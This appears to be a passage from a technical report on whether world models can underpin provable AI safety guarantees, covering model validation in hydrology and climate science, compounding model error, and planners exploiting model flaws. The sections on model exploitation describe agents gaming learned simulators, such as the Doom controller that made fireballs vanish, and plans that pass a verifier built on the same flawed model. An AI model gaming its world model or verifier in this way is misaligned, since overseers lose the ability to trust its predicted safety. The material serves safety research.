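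Oreskes and colleagues had already criticised the language of adequacy. In one note, they object that calling a model adequate for showing compliance with regulations leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. In another, they ask, "Who decides what is plausible and what is acceptable?" Parker's account leaves that question open, but anyone who applies it has to state the model's purpose, which others can then dispute.

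Another critic, the philosopher Joel Katzav, doubted that the standard was useful for climate models, because it is so hard to show that they can predict long-term change within a stated margin of error. Parker replies that evaluators can then consider an easier purpose, such as showing what could happen instead of what will. Knowing what could happen can be valuable for safety, since evaluators can rule out a collision without an exact forecast. But they need a list of possibilities that leaves out nothing important, which is difficult for the same reasons as before.

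### What happened when hydrologists checked old predictions

Hydrologists sometimes check a forecast years later against what happened, which they call a *post-audit*. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, did this for a model of two river basins in central Arizona. Another researcher had calibrated the model on data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to predict how water levels would change over the next ten years. Konikow compared those predictions with measurements from 77 wells. The predicted declines were too large by an average of 73 feet (22 m), with a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 m), and correlated poorly with the observed changes.

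The average error arose because the forecast assumed far more pumping than took place. But the water levels were not most wrong where the pumping estimates were most wrong, so the model probably had other faults. Konikow suggested that it treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional or ignored the sinking of the land. The model had agreed with forty years of data without either problem being noticed.

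An apparently successful forecast can be just as misleading. The US Geological Survey's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* describes a model of Nebraska's Blue River basin that predicted in 1965 how far water levels would fall by 1982. The predicted declines were fairly close in overall size to the measured ones, but the modellers had greatly underestimated how much water farmers would use for irrigation. With the true figure, the model would have predicted a much larger decline than the one that occurred.

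The model had apparently also been given too low a storage coefficient, which describes how much water the aquifer releases for each metre that the level falls. In the simplest case,

fall in level = net water removed ÷ (area × storage coefficient).

If a modeller halves both the water removed and the storage coefficient, the predicted fall in water level stays the same. The two errors in the Blue River model offset each other in this way. Anyone who compared only the water levels would have passed the model, but it would have given a wrong answer about the effect of pumping less.

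In the model of the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota, 98 to 99% of the pumped water leaked in from an aquifer above. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* puts the figure at 33%, with another 35 to 53% flowing in sideways through the aquifer itself. This structural error was in the *conceptual model*, the modeller's account of which processes matter and how they connect.

Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits in which no model had accurately predicted the future. The sample is small, and there are exceptions. *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* (2023) checked a model that had predicted how much water would have to be pumped out to lower a shallow water table. The predictions were close to what happened, but the original model had underestimated their uncertainty. This matters because a guarantee depends on the margin of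 error as much as on the central estimate.

The most useful figure for estimating how often a model's structure is wrong comes from *The conceptualization model problem* (Bredehoeft, 2005). It finds that "surprises", in which new data invalidate the prevailing conceptual model, occur in 20 to 30% of model analyses. In an editorial for the same journal, Voss (2005) summarised the rate as roughly a quarter. *From Models to Performance Assessment* (Bredehoeft, 2003) had warned that modellers can often calibrate a wrong conceptual model quite well, so a good fit doesn't rule out a surprise.

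Bredehoeft describes the data behind his estimate as limited. The estimate could be too high if hydrologists tend to write about the models that failed, or too low if many wrong models escape detection because nobody collects the data that would expose them. A model with the wrong structure may still serve a modest purpose. Even so, the estimate is far above the 10⁻³ probability of an inadequate model used in the earlier arithmetic. If the true figure were 0.2, the upper bound on the probability of harm would also be about 0.2, however strong the proof. The rate for groundwater doesn't apply to warehouse carts, but engineers who claim 10⁻³ for another domain should be able to explain why their models do so much better.

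Bredehoeft offers no ready remedy beyond collecting as many kinds of data as possible and staying willing to abandon the conceptual model. Comparing candidate models also helps, up to a point. *Ranking Competing geologic interpretations via foundation-model-assisted generative hydrologic inversion* (2026) compares an original and a revised conceptual model of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. The researchers ran each model 100 times, once with the measured water levels and 99 times with random noise of half a metre added. The revised model always did better, with an overall error of 7.6 times the assumed noise, against 8.6 for the original. This is a clear reason to prefer the revised model, but its errors are still large, and the ranking covers only models that someone has proposed.

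### Climate projections and weather forecasts

Climate models and weather models use many of the same equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Scientists test the two in very different ways because they can check a five-day forecast within a week but must wait decades to check a projection for 2100.

Several climate models in CMIP6, the most recent completed round of the international project that compares such models, simulated faster warming than other evidence supports. A standard measure for comparing models is how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) found values from 1.8 to 5.6 °C across 27 models, ten of them above 4.5 °C, and attributed the increase in these values since the previous round mainly to how the models represent clouds. In its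 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used several kinds of evidence and judged the likely range to be 2.5 to 4 °C.

Independent evidence can expose an error in a model even when nobody can test its main prediction directly for decades. *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues, 2020) showed that climate models with faster warming in recent decades also tend to project more future warming, so the observed trend counts against the fastest ones. The IPCC used such evidence to adjust its projections instead of simply averaging the models.

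The overall record of climate models is better than the CMIP6 episode suggests. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten agreed with the observations. Fourteen did once the comparison allowed for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences. Konikow drew the same distinction in Arizona, where part of the error came from the assumed pumping and part from the model. A team that uses a world model to check an AI system's plan must likewise test both the model and the conditions fed into it.

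Weather forecasters have a great advantage over both groups because they can check their forecasts against the actual weather every day. This lets them find and correct mistakes fast enough to improve steadily. *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of skill per decade, so that a six-day forecast became as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

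Simple statistics show how much this matters. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A ten-year groundwater forecast gets one test per decade. With n = 1, the formula only puts the failure rate below 95%, so a single success rules out almost nothing. A daily forecast gets 3,650 tests in that time, and a perfect record would put the failure rate below about 0.08%. No forecaster has a perfect record, and forecasts on consecutive days are not independent because the same weather can last for several days, but the gap is so wide that correcting for these problems hardly affects the comparison. Konikow's 77 wells were not independent tests either, since one wrong assumption about pumping affected the whole forecast.

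The daily forecasting record supports only the uses that produced it. It is much weaker evidence about storms so rare that forecasters have seen only a few, and it could not show that related equations would get the clouds right in a warmer climate. The record also covers the whole forecasting method, including the corrections forecasters apply for known biases in a model's output, so it does not apply to the model used without those corrections.

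### When validation works

These cases suggest four conditions that make it easier to validate a model.

The formula above shows statistically why **feedback needs to be frequent**. It also needs to be prompt, or people will act on a bad model for years before learning that it is bad.

**Models should be used within their tested range.** The US Geological Survey reports that post-audits often find the calibration period was too short. Processes that hardly matter when people pump a little water can become important when they pump a lot. If people must use a model outside the range of its data, they can at least test how well it predicts under changed conditions. Andréassian describes four increasingly difficult tests that the hydrologist Vit Klemeš proposed in 1986. In the first, a modeller calibrates on one period and tests on another. In the second, she calibrates on one river basin and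 tests on a neighbouring one. In the third, she uses contrasting periods, such as wet years for calibration and dry years for testing. In the fourth, she changes both the basin and the conditions. Andréassian and his colleagues have also called for "crash tests", which push models to their limits and a little beyond.

**Independently tested parts.** If hydrologists had reliably measured the storage coefficient in the Blue River basin by another method, the error in irrigation could not have masked the error in the coefficient. Similarly, an engineer who times the cart's brakes separately will find the 0.3-second delay that a single stopping distance does not reveal. However, Parker adds that a component with large errors may do no harm if another part of the model reliably compensates for them. Tests of the parts are therefore most informative when engineers also know how the parts interact.

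**Stable mechanisms.** Air obeys the same physical laws this week as last week, but groundwater levels depend partly on how much water farmers pump. That varies with crops, prices and rainfall, so even a perfect description of the rock would not be enough to predict the levels. People may also change their behaviour because of the system itself, as when drivers grow more aggressive around autonomous cars.

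The table gives a rough judgement of how four kinds of model compare.

| Model and use | Feedback | Tested range | Separate tests of parts | Stable mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather a few days ahead | Daily | Mostly inside it | Many | Yes |
| Climate in 2100 | Slow, but past changes help | Partly outside it | Many, though clouds remain difficult | The physics is stable; emissions are not |
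| Water levels a decade ahead | Often a single check | Often outside it, as pumping changes | Few, at scattered boreholes | The rock is stable; pumping is not |
| A warehouse cart's stopping distance | At every stop | Inside it, if the floor, load and speed stay the same | Easy | Until the brakes or tyres wear |

None of the conditions is strictly necessary. Climate scientists have made good projections with little direct feedback because they had other sources of evidence. But users have very little reason to trust a model that meets none of the four. A model of how strangers might misuse newly designed DNA would come close to meeting none, because misuse is rare and often secret, new designs fall outside past experience, and people adapt to controls.

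### Matching the evidence to the risk

Engineers still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Makers of medical devices have a procedure for this in V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The US Food and Drug Administration built on it in its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*.

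The procedure starts with the decision that the model will inform. The team writes down the question to be answered and the model's *context of use*, which is its exact role and scope in answering that question. The team then assesses the *model risk*, which combines *model influence* and *decision consequence*. Model influence is how much weight the model carries in the decision compared with other evidence, such as laboratory tests. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the team has to provide to support the model.

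V&V 40 divides the evidence into 13 factors. Some concern the software and its numerical errors, others the comparison with experiments, and the last two concern how relevant that comparison is to the intended use. For each factor, the team chooses how rigorous to be. In an experiment, for example, it might test one physical sample, several, or enough for a statistical analysis.

*Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework* (Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the method with a simulation that engineers use to estimate how much a blood pump damages red blood cells. The paper considers the same model in two contexts of use: supporting a patient during heart surgery and assisting a failing heart. The model needs a different amount of validation in each because the risks differ. This applies Parker's point that evidence that suffices for one use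 may fall short for another.

Applied to the warehouse cart, the same reasoning might give the following.

| Use of the braking model | Influence | Consequence of error | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how long deliveries take | High | A late pallet | A few timed runs |
| Choosing a stopping rule that engineers will then test on the real cart | Moderate | An injury, if the tests also miss the fault | Braking tests across the planned speeds and loads |
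| Approving a stopping rule without further tests | High | An injury | Many tests on several carts, including worn brakes and wet floors, with separate measurements of delay and grip |

The procedure still requires the team to judge what counts as high risk and how many samples are enough, and no number of samples will reveal a process that none of the tests triggers. The team must also specify the context of use, which is easy for a blood pump but much harder for an AI agent that might receive almost any task. The FDA's guidance covers models built on physics or known mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models, so a learned simulator would fall outside it.

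By the standard's logic, the "gatekeeper" that ARIA first envisaged would need the strongest evidence. If a proof from the world model alone decides whether a powerful system may act, both the model's influence and the consequences of an error are as high as they can be. Designers can reduce the model's influence by adding trials, human review or monitoring during operation, any of which might stop a harmful action that the model wrongly approves.

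## How model errors grow, and how planning seeks them out

Engineers usually test a model over short stretches, such as a single stop of the warehouse cart, but a guarantee may have to cover a whole shift. They therefore need to know how much a small error at each step can grow over many steps. Using the model to plan the cart's actions adds another problem, because the planner tends to choose actions for which the model predicts better results than the cart would get.

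### A small error at every step

Suppose a world model gives a probability for each possible next state, given the current state and action. The *total variation distance* between these probabilities and the real ones is the largest difference between the modeled and real chances of any single event. For example, if the model gives the wheels a 0.02% chance of slipping in the next tenth of a second, the real chance is 0.03%, and the two agree about everything else, the distance is 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴.

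Let δ be an upper limit on this distance for every state and action. Imagine running the model and the real system side by side, from the same starting state and under the same policy. As long as the two are in the same state, the policy chooses the same action in both, and a mathematician can pair up their random outcomes so that they reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ. They are therefore still together after n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. An accident can happen in one and not the other only if they have separated, so the probability of an accident within n steps differs between them by at most

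1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ nδ.

If a verifier proves that the risk in the model is at most p, the real risk is at most p + nδ. With δ = 10⁻⁴ and n = 1,000, a proved bound of 10⁻⁶ in the model gives a bound of only about 0.1 on the real risk. The table shows how much nδ adds to the bound for a cart that makes ten decisions a second.

| Steps | Time | nδ | 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 0.001 | 0.001 |
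| 100 | 10 seconds | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 1,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | 1 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | about 2 hours 47 minutes | 10 | 0.99995 |

After 17 minutes the bound nδ reaches 1 and is no longer informative, since no probability can be higher than that. To bring the bound for 1,000 steps down to about 10⁻⁵, the team would need δ to be about 10⁻⁸. Even if every disagreement between model and cart were immediately visible, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 million independent tests with no disagreements for each kind of situation.

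If the proved risk is zero, Dalrymple and colleagues' lower limit on the chance of staying safe for n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the believed probability that the model is wrong at each step. But doubts about a model often concern conditions that last for many steps. Suppose the floor is wet throughout one shift in a thousand and dry in all the others, and the model is wrong at every step of the wet shift and at no step of the rest. The chance that it is ever wrong during a shift is then 0.001. For a shift of 288,000 steps, the formula with ε = 0.001 gives a lower limit close to zero. That limit is valid, but it is of no use when errors come in clusters.

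### The simulation lemma

The corresponding result in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The lemma compares two Markov decision processes, which describe environments where the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. Both must have the same N states, and each state's reward and each transition's probability may differ between them by at most α.

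In the discounted form of the lemma, a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward it can expect. The lemma states that the value of any policy, from any starting state, differs between the two processes by at most ε if α is no larger than a constant times

(ε / (N T G))².

Here T is a number of steps, at least (1/(1 − γ)) log(R/(ε(1 − γ))), R is the largest possible reward, and G is an upper limit on the total reward over T steps. Kearns and Singh wanted to show that a system could learn to act well in an unknown environment in a reasonable time, so it mattered that the required accuracy depends on a power of the horizon and doesn't grow exponentially with it.

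Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the version that researchers now commonly use. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them exactly right, the error in value is at most

γδ/(1 − γ)².

This follows from the argument about accidents. After t steps, the model's probabilities for where the system is differ from the real ones by at most tδ, so the expected reward at that step is wrong by at most tδ. Discounting these errors and adding them up gives δ(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …), which equals γδ/(1 − γ)². The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. This bound grows with the square of the horizon because the system can collect a reward at every step, whereas the earlier bound counted an accident only once.

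With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. If δ is 10⁻⁴, the value could be wrong by up to 0.99 out of a possible 100, which many users would accept. With the same δ and γ = 0.9999, it could be wrong by up to 9,999 out of a possible 10,000, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr explain part of this looseness. The usual proof adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two sets of probabilities, which retains at least a fraction 1 − δ of its size at each step, as in the side-by-side argument. Their bound is the tightest possible under these assumptions. In the last example, it limits the error to about 5,000, roughly half the usual bound.

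### Loose bounds and unmeasurable errors

Most models do better than the worst case. A model may be wrong about things that don't affect safety, such as the colour of the pallets, or it may overestimate the danger. Errors can also shrink, for example if the cart measures its position again at every junction. But control engineers have found that feedback can make errors grow too.

The worst case is still an ordinary kind of model error. Suppose the real cart has a probability δ = 10⁻⁴ of brake failure at each step, and the model leaves this failure out. The predicted risk is zero, but the real risk over n steps is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, or about 9.5% for 1,000 steps. Lobel and Parr use the same kind of example to prove that their bound is tight. They compare a process that stays in a good state forever with one that has a small chance at each step of moving to a worthless state.

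Because δ limits the error in every state and for every action, the bound holds for any policy, including one that a planner has chosen. But *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such a limit is hard to achieve or even assess. Tests instead measure the average error on the data someone collected.

Some versions of the lemma use averages. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the total variation distance over the states and actions that a policy visits in the model, so the average depends on the policy. Another version, in the survey, has a separate term for how far a policy departs from the one that collected the data. An engineer who has measured the model's error on recorded trips can therefore say little about a policy that drives the cart in a new way, and planners are often used to find such policies.

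### Why a planner favours wrong predictions

Suppose a planner chooses among ten routes through the warehouse, each of which really takes 100 seconds. The model's predictions are right on average, but each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The planner picks the route with the shortest predicted time. On average, that prediction is 85 seconds with ten routes, 75 seconds with 100 routes, and 68 seconds with 1,000. A longer search finds larger errors in the same model. For the same reason, the winner of an auction is likely to have overpaid.

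So far all the routes have been equally good, so the planner has only produced a bad forecast. Now suppose that 900 familiar routes each take 100 seconds, and the model's predictions for them have a standard deviation of 1 second. Another 100 routes run through a part of the warehouse where nobody has collected data. They each take 150 seconds, and the model's predictions for them have a standard deviation of 30 seconds. The lowest predicted time will be about 97 seconds among the familiar routes and about 75 seconds among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will choose a slow, unfamiliar route about 98 times in 100.

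This model's typical error on recorded trips is about 1 second, but its error on the route the planner chooses is about 75 seconds. This is *model exploitation*, and it is why a model that was adequate for its earlier users may not be adequate for a planner.

Even a small error can reverse a choice. In an example from *Dual-Frontier* (2026), one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 49%, but the model estimates the second at 51%. A planner that relies on the model picks the worse action every time, even though the estimate is off by only two percentage points. This lowers the success rate by just one point, but the loss can be larger over a long horizon.

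*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model that doesn't rank every policy correctly must reverse at least one preference, rating the worse of two policies above the better, unless it rates all policies as equal. Treating only some unequal policies as equal doesn't avoid this. The proof assumes that the available policies include all small random variations on some policy, and that the environment has finitely many states and actions. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out reversals. The theorem doesn't show that a planner will find a reversal or that the reversal will matter.

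The same paper also limits how large a reversal can be. Let ε now be the largest reversal that a designer will tolerate, with rewards again between 0 and 1. The model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε in opposite directions if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

With δ = 10⁻⁴ and a tolerance of one unit of reward, planning is safe in this sense up to an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Planning ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

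Checking each plan with a verifier doesn't solve the problem if the verifier uses the same model. Suppose model error makes the verifier approve one in every thousand unsafe plans. A planner that generates 10,000 unsafe plans will then find about ten that pass. If breaking the rules saves time, those ten may well have the best scores. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar danger in the safety specification, where a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system plans well, and the same reasoning applies to the world model.

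### Cheating at Doom

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a task based on the shooting game Doom. The player must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of more than 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. They used these recordings to train one network to compress each frame to 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this learned simulation of the game.

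In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the model from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller sometimes moved in a way that made it vanish. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out in a retelling that players of the real game can't extinguish fireballs. The controller also had access to the model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

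Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game. The table gives the average scores and standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
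| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores inside the model did slightly worse in the real game than a player that moved at random, which scored 210 ± 108. Anyone choosing among the five controllers by their scores inside the model would have picked the one that did worst in the real game.

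The result at the lowest temperature overstates how much the controller exploited flaws in the model. At 0.10, the modelled monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it didn't need to search for a flaw. At 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model, which was harder to survive in. Too much randomness kept the controller from learning much, so Ha and Schmidhuber treat temperature as a parameter to tune. They could find out which setting worked only by testing the controller in the real game.

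### Measurements in newer models

World models have improved greatly since 2018, and researchers can now measure exploitation more directly. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested models that predict compressed representations of future images. A common planner for such models, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, draws new samples resembling those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round to see after which rounds it worked.

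In one task, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall. The plan succeeded in 56% of the problems after 11 rounds of planning, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though its predicted score kept improving. After 30 rounds, the plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In every case where a failed plan could be compared with an earlier successful plan for the same problem, the model gave the failed plan the better score.

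They ran this test on 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those it failed on none. So exploitation is common in these systems but far from universal.

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared how well one unchanged model predicted the outcomes of plans from different sources. The plans steered a simulated robot through a maze. At each of 300 points, they took eight plans from each source, reset the simulator to the same state before running each one, and compared the predicted distance from the goal with the real distance. Choosing at random would pick the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time. In the table, optimism is the average amount by which the real distance exceeded the prediction, in the units of the model's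 internal representation.

| Source of the plans | Correlation of predicted and real ranking | Best plan picked | Optimism | Real distance for the plan picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Long search through the model | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| A network trained to propose plans for a goal | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model was useful for judging recorded actions, but it did no better than guessing on plans that a long search had optimised against it. Its optimistic error on those plans was also nine times as large. A validation report based on the recorded actions would have been accurate but of little use to the planner's users. The search still had some value, because its plans ended closer to the goal than the recorded actions, which nobody had chosen with that goal in mind. In a related test, Liu and colleagues found that the first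 ten steps of optimisation reduced the real distance to the goal from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the distance was 23.4, and the optimistic error had nearly doubled since the start.

Other studies found less cause for concern. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that several planners were all too optimistic by similar amounts. A planner that combined gradient-based optimisation with random sampling exploited the model no more than sampling did. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. It suggests that the differences are small because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, and cautions that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

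These results don't contradict each other. A planner has little error to exploit if the model is accurate everywhere the planner can search, or if the planner stops searching early. But these experiments measured ordinary success on simulated tasks, mostly over short horizons, where a failure rate of a few per cent would count as good. They can't show that exploitation is rare enough to guarantee a failure rate of 10⁻⁶.

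### Looking less far ahead

The simplest way to limit this error is to run the model for only a few steps at a time. According to the survey, researchers such as Janner and colleagues (2019) kept imagined runs to fewer than ten steps because error grows with the square of the horizon. Reducing the effective horizon from 100 steps to 10 cuts the worst-case error in value by a factor of about a hundred. Short runs work only if the important consequences appear within those steps, or if something else estimates what comes later. A cart that plans one second ahead can enter an aisle where it will be trapped ten seconds later. Replanning at every step helps in a similar way, if the system can still recover from mistakes it has already made.

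*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a less restrictive form of the idea. It trains robot policies inside a video-generating model that sometimes shows a successful grasp where the real robot misses. Some imagined runs start just before a decisive moment, especially one where the current policy has failed, so that the model doesn't have to predict everything leading up to it.

They also retrain the model on the improved policy's behaviour. They first trained the model on 1,500 runs by the original policy. After a stage of policy training in that model, they collected 1,000 runs by the new policy and used them to refine the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does something similar with a planner by carrying out its proposed actions in the real dynamics and training the model on the results. This directly addresses the mismatch between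 the training data and the states a planner's actions lead to.

On four sets of simulated tasks, Jiang and colleagues' method raised the starting policy's success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that trained in a learned model without these precautions reached 50.9% and made no progress on the longest tasks. The new method also used a better video model, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the precautions.

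Retraining requires carrying out plans that may fail. That is acceptable when a robot might drop a cup, but not when the failure could be the kind of accident that a safety guarantee is supposed to prevent. Each round of retraining also produces a new policy, which may reach situations that the last round didn't cover and where the model is wrong.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

A team can also leave a model's errors in place and try to keep the planner away from them. One method is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement among their predictions as a sign that they lack data. This works if the models make different mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components that fail independently, each at most once in n uses, fail together at most once in n² uses. But if five networks all learn braking from trips on dry floors, they may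 all make nearly the same wrong prediction for a wet floor. An ensemble is better at revealing a shortage of data than at revealing a variable that every model leaves out.

The usual way to use such an estimate is to subtract a penalty. Let u(a) be the estimated uncertainty about action a, and let λ set the strength of the penalty. The planner then maximises

predicted score(a) − λu(a).

If the model's error about every action a is at most λu(a), an action's true score is never lower than its predicted score minus λu(a). A planner that chooses the action with the highest value of this lower bound gets a true score at most 2λu(b) below that of any alternative b. It therefore does nearly as well as the best action for which u is small, even if the model is badly wrong about other actions.

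In the warehouse example, suppose the planner adds twice the standard deviation to each predicted time. The best familiar route then scores about 99 seconds and the best unfamiliar one about 135, and the planner chooses an unfamiliar route about 1 time in 100, down from 98. This works only if the team knows that the standard deviation for unfamiliar routes is 30 seconds. If they believed it was 1 second for every route, the penalty would add 2 seconds to every predicted time and the planner would make the same choices as before.

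MOReL, a 2020 method described in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, is a more drastic version. It changes the model so that any highly uncertain transition leads to a state the agent cannot leave, and it comes with strong guarantees about the resulting policy. Another approach keeps a set of models and plans for the worst of them.

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a penalty when training robots on generated video. They first train a network to estimate how unreliable each clip is, by comparing generated clips with recordings of what really happened. They then multiply the clip's reward by 1 − αH, where H is the estimate, from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In simulation, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for their own version of WoVR without its retraining step. On a real robot, success over two tasks rose from 67.5% to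 80%, but that is only five more successes in 40 attempts.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of unreliability is only a proxy for whether a clip is physically correct. Tian and colleagues show how such measures can fail. They tried to identify bad plans by how far the predicted outcome lay from anything in the training data, but this was close to random guessing. The planner had optimised the prediction to look like a normal arrival at the goal, so it looked normal whether or not the plan worked. Restricting actions to the range seen in training only reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% on the task with the wall, and made no difference on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In the cube task, the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly.

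A check that used information outside the predicted outcome did better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from two successive predicted states, what the actions between them added up to. They penalised plans whose actions didn't match the estimate, which raised success on the task with the wall from 39% to 76%. The check assumes that actions leave a recognisable trace in the states, and that the planner can't find plans that exploit errors in both networks. The planner had been exploiting an error in the training data, where recorded positions disagreed with the images. A model retrained on corrected data succeeded 82% of the time.

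The strength of each of these penalties has to be set, and the best setting varies. Chen and colleagues found that α = 0.3 worked best on two groups of tasks and α = 1 on a third, so they chose α for each group by measured success. Ha and Schmidhuber also used scores from the real game to find a good temperature. A team that uses a model because real trials are too dangerous can't tune a penalty this way, and must justify its strength with other evidence.

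## What control engineers learned from guarantees that failed

Control engineers design the devices that keep an aircraft level or a car at a steady speed. They call the machine or process under control the *plant*, and they usually rely on *feedback*, in which a controller measures the plant's behavior and corrects it. Their most basic requirement is *stability*, which means the plant settles after a disturbance instead of swinging more and more widely. For more than sixty years they have proved such properties from explicit mathematical models and then built the systems, so their experience is a good test of the claim that a proof only moves the reliability problem elsewhere.

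### An optimal controller with no margin for error

In the late 1950s engineers began using computers to calculate the best controller for a given model. One very popular method was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The designer writes linear equations for the plant, adds random disturbances and measurement noise, and chooses a cost function that penalises squared deviations and squared control effort. The resulting controller has two parts. A *Kalman filter* runs a copy of the model and corrects it with each measurement to estimate the plant's state. A *regulator* multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to produce the next command. According to a theorem called the separation principle, designing these parts separately gives the lowest expected cost.

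Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, note that designers could automate the method and used it for spacecraft and aircraft, where good models were often available. They also note that a regulator that measures the whole state exactly stays stable if the actuator (a motor, for instance) has at least half its modelled strength, with no upper limit. Engineers call this tolerated range the *gain margin*. Whether the full LQG controller also had a guaranteed margin was an open question until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract is "There are none," showed that it did not.

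The proof is a single example, which Tu (2017) works through in detail. The plant has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w and dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w.

Here u is the controller's command and w is a random disturbance with variance σ². The controller measures only x₁, with noise of variance 1. Without control, x₁ and x₂ both grow. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q means the designer wants tight control.

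The optimal regulator adds up the two estimated variables and commands −f times the sum, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter compares each measurement with its prediction and corrects both estimates by d times the difference, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ²). Now suppose that the motor pushes m times as hard as the model assumes. The filter still assumes m = 1. The plant and the filter together have four variables, which evolve as combinations of terms eˢᵗ, where s solves

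s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + (d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df)s + 1 + (1 − m)df = 0.

Every such term dies out only if all the coefficients are positive. The last coefficient is positive only if m < 1 + 1/(df), so a motor stronger than that makes the system unstable.

| q and σ² | d and f | Extra motor strength that causes instability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.67% |
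| 10,000 | 102 | 0.0096% |
| about 100 million | 10,000 | 0.000001% |

The regulator alone would not cause this failure. If it could measure both variables exactly, the equation would be s² + (fm − 2)s + 1 = 0, which is stable whenever m exceeds 2/f. Since f is always above 4, half the modelled strength is enough for stability. The filter removes this tolerance because it uses the model to predict the effect of the controller's commands. When the motor pushes harder than predicted, the filter's estimate of the state is wrong, and the regulator acts on that estimate.

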